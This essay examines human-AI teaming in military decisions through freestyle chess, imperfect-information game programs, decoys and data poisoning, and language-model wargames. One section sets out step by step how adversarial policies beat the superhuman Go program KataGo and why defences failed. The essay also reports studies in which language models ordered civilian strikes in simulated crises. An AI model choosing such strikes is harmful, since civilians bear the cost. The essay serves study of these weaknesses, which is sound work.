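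By July 2026, AI was also flying a modified standard F-16, and a pilot could switch between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says that AI systems now "routinely fly mock dogfights" within visual range. The next step is combat at longer range. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI will perform at that range and how far people can trust it. None of these published results compares a pilot and an AI working together with the same AI working alone.

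### A machine that waits for the pilot

Ordinary F-16s already have a system that takes control when the pilot is too slow. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, watched from another aircraft and shouted over the radio for the student to recover as the jet fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. Less than four seconds before it would have crashed, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself. O'Sullivan understood the problem and knew the solution, but he couldn't do anything in time.

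The jet had an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control. Its designers set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots sometimes need to fly low, and they will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, as many did with early versions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system therefore acts only at the last instant.

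According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and an automatic ground collision avoidance system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

The early test team let pilots override the system at any time, but testing cast doubt on this choice. In NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, says that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum safe altitude. The aircraft could lose hundreds of feet in a lapse of 0.3 seconds. Lockheed Martin's description of the system still includes a pilot override.

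The system shows that a person and a machine can work together even when the critical decision takes less than a second. But it reverses the roles of freestyle chess, because the human makes the choices and the machine corrects them. Its goal is also unusually simple, since no pilot wants to hit the ground. A machine that has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile has a much harder job, because an aircraft, unlike the ground, can manoeuvre and disguise what it is.

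### Deciding before the fight

If people won't have time to decide during a fight, they can make some decisions beforehand. Work gave the example of telling an unmanned aircraft to scan an area and fire if it finds an aircraft that doesn't send a friendly identification signal. He also described Kaminski's idea of a pilot turning six knobs to give tasks to four unmanned wingmen.

Palmer suggests that commanders could choose how much control to keep. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before acting. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless the person stops it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts alone. A commander who expected a drone attack could choose one of these modes in advance and change it as the attack developed. The Air Force is also working on ways to enforce limits that people set beforehand. DefenseScoop reports that a second X-62A experiment in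 2026 evaluated software meant to keep an AI agent within such limits.

A veto helps only if the person has time to use it. Palmer admits that it can be hard to determine how or when a person could intervene. When a missile is 50 seconds away, a human on the loop may have little more influence than a human out of the loop.

Deciding beforehand avoids the delay, but then nobody can correct an unexpected error during the fight. If a friendly aircraft's identification equipment failed, the unmanned aircraft would fire at it under the rule in Work's example, and the person who set the rule could not stop the attack.

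An unmanned aircraft carrying out preset orders is more like the unattended chess engines of 2014, which played from their owners' opening books, than like a centaur. If the centaurs' narrow lead over those engines is relevant to combat at all, it supports keeping a person involved during the fight.

Palmer uses the 2005 freestyle chess tournament to support his proposals, but he also argues that the Air Force should reduce the human role in decisions "whenever possible". Stephen and Cramton won that tournament by doing nearly the opposite. They stopped to question their engines at every important decision.

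Preparation won some freestyle games, such as Flyingfatman's victory over Mission Control in 2007. But Flyingfatman knew the starting position and the rules, and could study its opponent's earlier games. Its players were also still there to choose moves when their preparation ran out.

Work's example of seven missiles attacking a group of ships is closer to the teamwork in freestyle chess, because the commander can adjust the plan between salvos. Ten minutes between salvos would give the commander eight times as long as a freestyle player had for an average move. With only ten seconds, the machine would probably have to plan the next salvo alone.

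## What changes when the enemy hides, bluffs and attacks the computer?

Hidden information by itself doesn't give people an advantage over machines. Programs now beat the best human players at poker, Stratego and a version of chess in which each side sees only part of the board. Deception is a bigger problem. An enemy in war can fake evidence as well as hide it, and even a superhuman program can have a weakness that opponents exploit repeatedly. An enemy can also cut the connection between a person and a computer, which no freestyle team could do to its rivals.

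### Why hidden information changes the calculation

The Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that three quarters of what a commander acts on is "wrapped in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* quotes the passage and describes thirty years of American efforts to see through the fog with better sensors.

Chess players don't know each other's plans, but they see the same pieces. An engine can therefore search forward from the current position without considering what either player would have done in some other position.

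In Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two cards that the other can't see, and there are 1,326 possible two-card combinations. A large bet suggests a strong hand, but how strongly depends on how often the opponent would also bet with a weak one. The player therefore has to estimate the probability of each hand the opponent might hold, based partly on what the opponent would have done with other cards. Likewise, the player's own strong hands win more money if the opponent knows that the player sometimes bluffs.

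Players also have to avoid being predictable. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north, where success is worth 3 points, or in the south, where it is worth 1. The defender has one reserve force and must place it before seeing the attack, and an attack that meets the reserve fails. An attacker who always goes north, towards the better target, will soon find the reserve there every time. If the attacker goes north with probability p, the average gain is:

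reserve in the north: 1 × (1 − p)

reserve in the south: 3 × p

The two are equal when p is 1/4, so the attacker should attack the better target only a quarter of the time, and will then average 0.75 points wherever the defender puts the reserve. By the same reasoning, the defender should guard the north three quarters of the time. A plan that mixes moves at random is called a mixed strategy. When neither side can do better by changing its own plan, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Chess engines don't need mixed strategies, because a perfect chess move stays perfect even if the opponent knows it is coming.

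### Poker, fog-of-war chess and Stratego

Hidden information protected human players for a while. By 2018 programs had beaten top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but their methods didn't carry over easily to larger games. The poker programs could consider every combination of hands that the two players might hold, about 1.6 million, but most other games have far too many hidden possibilities for a program to consider them all.

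*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) studies fog-of-war chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and can lose by moving their own king into an attack they couldn't see. At a given moment, a million positions, and sometimes a billion, may fit what a player has seen. A player who also considers what the opponent might believe, and what the opponent might think the player believes, can face 10¹⁸ positions.

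Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, avoids most of that work. It keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random to examine. It ignores positions that matter only at the far end of a chain such as "I know that you know that I know". It builds a tree of possible moves for both players from the remaining positions and calculates an approximate Nash equilibrium. It then extends the tree along the more promising lines and recalculates until its time runs out. It uses Stockfish's evaluation to judge the positions at the ends of those lines. It picks its move at random from at most three candidates, but doesn't randomize when that looks unsafe.

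Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com's fog-of-war list by 16 games to 4, a score that implies a lead of about 241 rating points. The human had a night to study the first ten games before playing the last ten. The match was short, but two equal players would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 85 matches.

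These games were fast, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, or about five seconds a move over 60 moves, which suits a machine. Obscuro also gained less from extra time the more it already had. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4 percent against a version of itself with half the time, but with 16 seconds per move it scored only 52.3 percent against a version with 8. People might do better at the pace of freestyle chess, though fog-of-war players rarely play slow games.

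Stratego hides much more information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays secret until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that its program DeepNash reached the top three that year on Gravon, a large online Stratego site. The best human players were still better. In *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, Guinness describes DeepNash bluffing and passing up captures to keep its own ranks secret.

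That changed with Ataraxos, the program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). One network learned to move the pieces by playing against itself, and another learned to arrange them at the start. A third, the belief network, learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far by checking its guesses against the real pieces in practice games. In a real game, Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from the belief network, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts towards the moves that do best overall.

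Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. That is 85 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points, even though upsets are more common in Stratego than in chess. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

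A newer result comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which both players move at once, every half second, and see only their own territory and the squares next to it. They can feint on one side and attack on the other, or send an army around through squares the opponent can't see. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

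The goal is to capture the enemy's base, and Straka and colleagues also found that one part of the network concentrated on the area where the base was likely to be, something like a belief about its location. After the armies had met, but before the program had seen the base, this part pointed to the right block of squares 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess.

None of these matches included a human-machine team, so they can't show whether a person could help Obscuro or Ataraxos play better. A person might, since Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton found ways to help their engines in 2005, though both men were much further behind those engines than the top fog-of-war player is behind Obscuro. But the results refute the simple argument that machines need human partners because they can't handle uncertainty or bluffing.

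It is less clear how far the results apply to combat. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work on problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their Stratego simulator ran millions of moves a second and reproduced the rules exactly. Obscuro borrowed its evaluation of positions from Stockfish, an excellent engine for ordinary chess. It scored 81.9 percent against a version in which Zhang and Sandholm replaced that evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares. A military program would have neither a perfect simulator nor a comparable way to evaluate positions in war.

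Players in these games also know what the opponent might be hiding. A Stratego player doesn't know where the enemy's highest-ranking piece is, but knows that it exists and what it can do. In June 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and destroyed about a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) uses the attack as an example of how well militaries can still surprise each other. A Russian program with excellent estimates of where Ukraine's missiles and aircraft were could have missed the attack if nobody had programmed it to consider trucks.

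### Decoys and false data

Freestyle teams could mislead each other about themselves, as Stephen and Cramton did by keeping their names and preparation secret. In the third game of their final, they played an ordinary seventh move instead of Stephen's usual one, because they thought an unusual move might make Vladimir Dobrov stop and think. They also watched his clock. When Dobrov, who had played the first few moves almost instantly, began taking two or three minutes for each one, they concluded that he wasn't fully prepared, as they explained in ChessBase's report.

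In freestyle chess, Dobrov always knew where the pieces were. His opponent, ZackS, could not make a false rook appear on his screen or make his copy of Fritz rate a losing position as good.

Even in Stratego, a player who bluffs by moving a weak piece as if it were a strong one still has a piece on that square, whereas in war there may be nothing there. During the Second World War, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists, nicknamed Ruperts, to draw the enemy to the wrong places. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) cites them as a precedent for newer methods, such as false signals and camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor. An army could use these to make an enemy's computer report forces where there are none. Any civilians at the false location may then be attacked.

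Data poisoning begins before the battle. An attacker slips false examples into the data a program learns from, so that the program later makes mistakes the attacker can predict. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese military trains for what it calls "counter-AI warfare". Its troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed bad data to an opponent's systems and to swamp battlefield computers with noise.

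A little arithmetic shows how much damage a good decoy can do. Suppose an enemy has 10 real missile launchers and 40 decoys. A program correctly identifies 90 percent of the launchers and mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for launchers. It will report 9 real launchers and 4 decoys, so 69 percent of its targets are real. Then the enemy builds better decoys, and the program mistakes 60 percent of them for launchers:

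share of targets that are real = 9 / (9 + 24) ≈ 0.27

The program recognises launchers as well as before, but nearly three quarters of its targets are now fake. If it was trained on the old decoys, it will still report 69 percent confidence. Chess engines don't have this problem because they are given the true position, though they can still misjudge it.

Some analysts expect AI to help the side that is hiding more than the side searching for it. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argues that "technologies of misdirection are winning" against the old American goal of seeing the whole battlefield. Edward Geist has since argued that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. On this view, AI could help preserve nuclear deterrence by making a surprise attack on a rival's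 weapons less likely to succeed. War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* predicts that AI will make military deception both better and more common. These are forecasts, and better sensors could prove them wrong. Even so, a commander who relies on a machine should expect the enemy to study what it is built to detect.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

An opponent can fool a strong program without hiding pieces or feeding it false data. In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Both players can see everything, as in chess. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional when it searches deeply.

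Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position, but they didn't look at the numbers inside its network.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely, so the team trained another attacker against the repaired version.

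The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

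The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beat professionals. An Elo rating doesn't capture this kind of strength because it ranks players on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer. On a public server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

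This is some of the best evidence that a human partner could help a superhuman machine. The error rate in the override condition is usually an average over ordinary games, but an enemy doesn't have to play ordinary games. Suppose a program has a blind spot that makes it lose one game in 10,000. In ordinary games, a partner who watches for that mistake will almost never be useful. But if an opponent learns how to create positions that expose the blind spot, the program may lose nearly every game, and the same partner could save most of them.

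But the partner would have to know about the blind spot. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before they found it with a computer.

### Three attempts to repair the program

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 search steps.

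Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had practised for longer, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause. Each defence failed against newly trained attackers:

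| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
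| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separate attacker in the table won 81 percent of games when the defended program searched briefly, but only 4 percent when that program searched eight times as much. Training the attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

Most of the successful attacks used another version of the ring. The 91 percent result came from a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against a known attack is fairly easy, but that nobody had found a way to stop an attacker who can keep adapting.

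According to KataGo's training site, its main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. They are stronger than the old networks, but there is no good reason yet to assume that they lack the weakness, because the 2024 transformer had it too.

An enemy might find it harder to attack a military program this way. Wang and colleagues could play against KataGo as often as they liked, while armed forces keep their software secret. When the ring attacker faced two other superhuman Go programs without any further training, it won only 6.1 percent and 3.5 percent of its games. But secrecy may not last through a long war if the enemy can capture a working drone. People have also beaten several Go programs they had no special access to, because they understood the ring attack and could adjust it.

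### Cutting off the computer

A freestyle player could lose an internet connection by accident, but no team was allowed to attack a rival's. Such attacks are an obvious thing to try in war, and Work expected them, but he didn't explain what would happen to a centaur that lost its computer.

Andrew Lohn, then a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote about this problem in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020), in response to a call for ideas from a national commission on AI that Work co-chaired. He used an example from the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, who could prepare with engines but not consult them during play.

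In the second game, Caruana had Black in a well-known opening. His computers had helped him find his tenth move, which masters had almost always ignored. It may even have been weaker than the usual moves, but Carlsen realised that he was now facing Caruana's "computer help" as well as Caruana. The computers would already have examined any strong, natural reply. Seven moves later, Carlsen had what looked like a perfect combination but didn't play it, because he suspected that Caruana was still following his preparation.

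Lohn thought troops cut off from their computers might react like Carlsen. If the enemy did something strange, the troops would assume that a superhuman machine had planned it and had already worked out their likely responses. They might then become extremely cautious, or do something so odd that no computer would have considered it. The enemy could exploit this by making strange moves that no computer had recommended.

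The example is useful but limited. Carlsen had not lost a computer during the game, and he had prepared with one too. He drew, as the players did in all twelve games of the match, so his caution lost him half a point at most. A commander who retreats from a bluff could lose much more. Carlsen was also the best player in the world without a computer, while officers who have always worked with one may be out of practice when they lose it.

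How much a team loses depends on which partner the jamming removes. Take the earlier example in which a machine alone gets 90 percent of decisions right and a team gets 93.2 percent, ignoring delays. Suppose that the person alone gets 70 percent right. If the person is at the front and the computer is in a distant data centre, the team's average when the connection works for a share r of decisions is:

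0.932r + 0.70(1 − r)

This falls below 90 percent once r drops below about 0.86. If jamming blocks more than about one decision in seven, a machine that could work alone at the front would do better than the team.

If the machine is at the front and the person is far away, as with a drone, jamming cuts the person off. If the commanders have agreed to let the drone carry on without them, it can act alone and still get 90 percent right, so the centaur loses little. Otherwise the drone waits for orders and does nothing. This is why Work's fifth building block was a weapon that keeps functioning under jamming. If an enemy can reliably break the connection, both sides have a reason to build more independent machines, or to put the computer and the person in the same vehicle.

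### Work's thinking adversary

The Go studies support Work's point, reported by Breaking Defense, that automated systems rely on old data while a "thinking adversary" keeps changing strategy. KataGo kept making the same mistake, and it took months of extra training to learn a defence that a new attacker soon got around. People need much less help, and Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily be taught to avoid the ring attack. A human partner who had been taught this could have caught KataGo's mistake in time.

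Stratego is a good counterexample. Ataraxos didn't change its strategy during its match with Niemeijer, and he knew it wouldn't. He had three weeks to study its play for weaknesses, with a cash bonus for every win, and he won one game. A good mixed strategy doesn't have to adapt. The attacker who goes north a quarter of the time will average 0.75 points against any defender. Ataraxos and KataGo also learned mainly from games against themselves, so they weren't limited to records of past human play.

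Niemeijer was only one opponent, though, and he was looking for weaknesses by hand. People had also played KataGo for years before a computer found the ring attack. Ataraxos might have a similar flaw that only a specially trained program would find, and 20 games are too few to rule that out. Work's point applies most clearly to programs that recognise vehicles or radar signals. These do learn from old examples, and an enemy can make something the examples don't include.

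But people are easy to deceive as well. The Ruperts were meant to fool soldiers, decades before computers could recognise parachutes. The drones hidden in trucks, which Singer gives as an example, worked against a military full of experienced officers. If a decoy fools the machine, a person looking at the same image may believe it too, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, will make this more likely.

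Suppose that decoys raise a machine's error rate from 10 percent to 30 percent. Under the override condition, a partner who catches half the errors and spoils one good decision in fifty now adds 0.150 − 0.014, or about 14 good decisions in every hundred, compared with about 3 before the decoys appeared. This is the benefit Work had in mind. But if the same decoys also fool the partner, who then catches only one error in twenty, the gain is 0.015 − 0.014, or almost nothing.

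So a thinking adversary is a good reason to keep a person involved if the person knows something the machine doesn't. An officer might ask a scout to look at the launcher, notice that it hasn't moved for a week, or remember that the enemy used the same trick last month. Singer and Graham report that Chinese commanders already train their teams to spot when their machines are wrong. An officer who has only the machine's picture and ten seconds to approve it is unlikely to catch the trick.

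## What changes when there are no fixed rules or agreed score?

In chess, the rules settle the possible moves, their effects and the value of each result before play begins. In many wartime decisions, people have to work out what their options are and what would count as success, which no freestyle player had to do. They also have a harder time learning when to trust the machine, because they can't check its advice against thousands of finished games. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, can now draft military plans without a fixed list of moves, but in a 2026 test they missed about two thirds of the points that planners had to infer for themselves.

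### What the rules of chess supply

An engine needs a complete list of legal moves, or it could miss the best one. It must be able to compute the exact position each move leads to. It also needs a result that both players accept, because its evaluation estimates how the game will end. With these, an engine that learns by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, can play as many practice games as its hardware allows.

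Games with hidden information still have fixed rules and an agreed score. In Stratego, Ataraxos couldn't see the ranks of its opponent's pieces, but the rules for how each type of piece moves and how the game is won were fixed and known.

### Whether to strike a bridge

A chess player can't invent a new kind of move halfway through a game, but in combat nobody can prove that a list of either side's options is complete. Suppose a commander is deciding whether to destroy a road bridge that enemy tanks may soon cross. A planning program might offer an air strike, a missile strike or no strike. The commander could also crater the approach road, prepare the bridge for demolition and wait, or threaten to destroy it unless the enemy halts. The enemy may have a ferry or a floating bridge that isn't on anyone's list.

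The effects of an action in combat are also uncertain. In chess, a bishop that captures a knight always removes it from the board. A missile fired at a bridge may miss, or destroy a span that enemy engineers replace in two days. It may also cut a water main under the roadway, or leave the commander's own troops without a crossing when they counterattack a week later.

The commander also has no single agreed goal. The army wants to delay the tanks, a nearby town needs the road for its evacuation, and the government wants to keep an ally that opposes attacks on civilian infrastructure. If peace talks start the next morning, the government may then prefer an intact bridge. In many conflicts, according to Mind Matters' *Why AI Can’t Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* (2019), "neither side truly understands what they were trying to achieve, even after the fact".

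The law adds duties that have no equivalent in chess. A bridge that carries both tanks and ambulances is a dual-use object, and the commander has to weigh its military value against the expected harm to civilians. A chess server rejects illegal moves, but an unlawful strike is still physically possible, so a person or program has to identify it as unlawful and prevent it.

Finally, combat lacks repeated practice under the same conditions. Armies have destroyed many bridges, but rarely with the same weapons, against the same enemy and in the same political situation. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there have been no nuclear wars between states.

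### Prediction and judgment

Part of a commander's job is to work out how good or bad each outcome would be, which a chess engine does not need to do. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) call this process of determining payoffs "judgment". They treat AI as a better way of making predictions.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, applied this distinction to war. A news release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay worked, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. But armies at war may have little of either. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect that relying more on AI will make people more important in war and cause friction and controversy within military organisations.

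The bridge shows why better predictions may not settle a decision. Let p be the probability that a strike delays the tanks, B the value of that delay, and K the cost of the strike, including harm to civilians and damage to the alliance. Assume that the army pays this cost whether or not the strike works, and compare everything with leaving the bridge alone. The strike is worthwhile if:

pB > K, or p > K/B

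Suppose a program correctly predicts that a strike has an 80 percent chance of success. A commander who thinks the harm from striking is half as large as the benefit of success should strike, because 0.8 is more than 0.5, but one who puts the harm at nine tenths of the benefit should not. Raising the chance of success to 85 percent wouldn't change either decision. More sensor data can improve that estimate, but it can't establish how much an ally's trust is worth compared with a two-day delay.

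The rules of chess already define what counts as a good outcome, so everything a freestyle team contributed to choosing moves was prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. When Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton coached their engines, they were trying to predict which move was most likely to win. They never had to ask whether winning was worth what it would take. The need for judgment is a good reason to involve people in war, but the success of the centaurs therefore provides no evidence for it.

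A government could set the values in advance and let a machine act on them, without a person taking part in every decision. That would work as long as the values stayed the same, but in the bridge example they change overnight when the peace talks start.

In the subtitle of an earlier version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay call human judgment "a strategic liability" as well as an organisational strength.

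### Boyd's "orientation" and the AI general

Before weighing outcomes, a commander has to understand what is happening. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Officers often take this to mean that the side that completes the loop faster will win. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this reading neglects orientation, the step Boyd considered most important. People orient themselves by interpreting what they see in light of their culture, past experience and events as they unfold. Their interpretation affects what they look for next.

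A camera near the bridge might count forty trucks heading west at night. An officer who has spent months in the area may know that farmers there move their harvest after dark to avoid drones, or that the enemy's last attack began with trucks like these, but the count would be the same in either case.

Johnson argues that programs trained on fixed data lack this wider context, and that a real adversary will try to change whatever rules exist. He accepts that AI can excel at bounded tasks, such as simulated dogfights and the video game StarCraft II. But he doesn't think this success carries over to questions such as when a state should stop escalating and seek peace.

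Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command requires abduction, or reasoning from particular facts to their best explanation, while machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. A commander might learn by induction that heavy traffic on a bridge usually comes before an attack. If the traffic suddenly stops, the commander might infer by abduction that the enemy expects a strike and has built another crossing just below the surface of the water. Hunter and Bowen think that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, and therefore that more data and computing power won't produce an AI general.

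They apply this to small decisions as well as large ones. The episode notes for *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, an Angry Planet podcast interview with them, include the line "Targeting things is a command decision". By that standard, a person should decide whether to strike the bridge.

Hunter and Bowen identify a real difficulty, but "never" is too strong. Ataraxos explains particular evidence when it infers an opponent's hidden pieces from their moves, although the rules give it every possible explanation. A language model has no such list and could suggest the underwater crossing. A commander would care less about whether this counts as abduction than about how often such suggestions are right, which people can test.

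In one informal test at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, Army officers training as strategists used Donovan, a planning tool that ran on the language model GPT-4o, to prepare American responses to a Chinese cyber attack. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and that Donovan didn't bring it up. They see this as a failure of abductive reasoning.

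That reading is doubtful. A possible link between a Chinese attack and Taiwan is not unprecedented, and the students missed it too. The facilitator who noticed the omission said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

### More work for people, less feedback

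When a problem has no fixed rules or agreed score, it is easier to see how a person could help a machine that calculates better. The person might think of an option that nobody had listed, realise that the government's aims have changed, or refuse an unlawful strike. War Room (2026), the War College's online journal, describes a similar case for human-AI teams, which is that people and machines each have valuable decision-making abilities that the other can't replicate.

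But the lack of fixed rules or an agreed score also makes it harder to learn to work well with a machine. Stephen and Cramton could learn when to trust their engines because each of Stephen's 10,000 or more practice games ended in an indisputable result.

Suppose a planning program is right 80 percent of the time. To estimate that figure to within about ten percentage points either way, an officer would need to see roughly 64 comparable cases:

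2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.10

Stephen's practice games would have covered that more than 150 times over. A commander may never see 64 comparable bridges. The commander also won't be sure which recommendations were right, because there is no way to go back and try the alternative. If the tanks never come, the strike may have stopped them, or the enemy may never have planned to send them.

This creates a problem for the override condition, which requires someone to tell errors from good choices. Regan could use Stockfish to grade freestyle moves. But if an officer cancels a strike to protect civilians, a colleague who puts less weight on civilian harm may think the cancellation was an error, even if the two agree on every fact.

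A second War College game, on 18 July 2025, shows what can happen when people don't know how far to trust a machine. Early in the game, a team asked Donovan for a plan and received one that ignored resource limits. The players discovered the flaw after thirty minutes, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf thought the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. People could find this mistake by checking the plan against their supplies, but they might not discover for months that a plan had alienated an ally.

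### Language models in simulated crises

A simulation can supply the missing rules by giving both sides a list of actions, calculating the effects and declaring a winner. A program can then practise in it many times. A War on the Rocks article proposes running repeated wargames with AI players as controlled experiments, while calibrating those players. But as Compound Security Unlocked's *The Knowledge Trap* points out, a simulation's scoring and victory conditions reflect its designers' judgment, so a program that practised the bridge decision a million times would learn how much the designers thought the bridge was worth.

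Language models offer another way to narrow the gap, because their output can include options that no designer has listed. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which began in 2025, already uses them to draft operation plans and run automated wargames, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025).

Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now out of date. All three models chose civilian targets in some of the simulations. Gemini 2.5 ordered an average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation and Llama 3.1 ordered 3.47. Drinkall concluded that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. In the bridge example, each model would have its own value of K/B, which the commander might never have seen or agreed to.

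In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose what to do. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, but it became far more willing to escalate when there was one and won six of those eight games. The deadlines were part of different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of other details of the scenarios.

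Each of these games had a winner, which may have made concessions look worse than they would in a real crisis. Panda and Reddie suggest another cause, which is that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They also warn that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They see more promise in using the models to write scenarios, suggest enemy responses and analyse notes from games with human players.

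The models can also be inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, running each prompt five times with the answers in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of prompts. There is no sign that the models were following a mixed strategy, as a good poker program does. It is hard to learn to trust an adviser whose recommendation changes when someone repeats the question.

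*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on planning. It tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff defines the problem before proposing a solution. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. Another model then graded the brief against a list of requirements written by experts.

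In one scenario, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians without a UN mandate while also planning for possible regime change. A good brief has to cover the conflict between these aims and the risk that the regime-change plans will make the protection mission look like a pretext for invasion.

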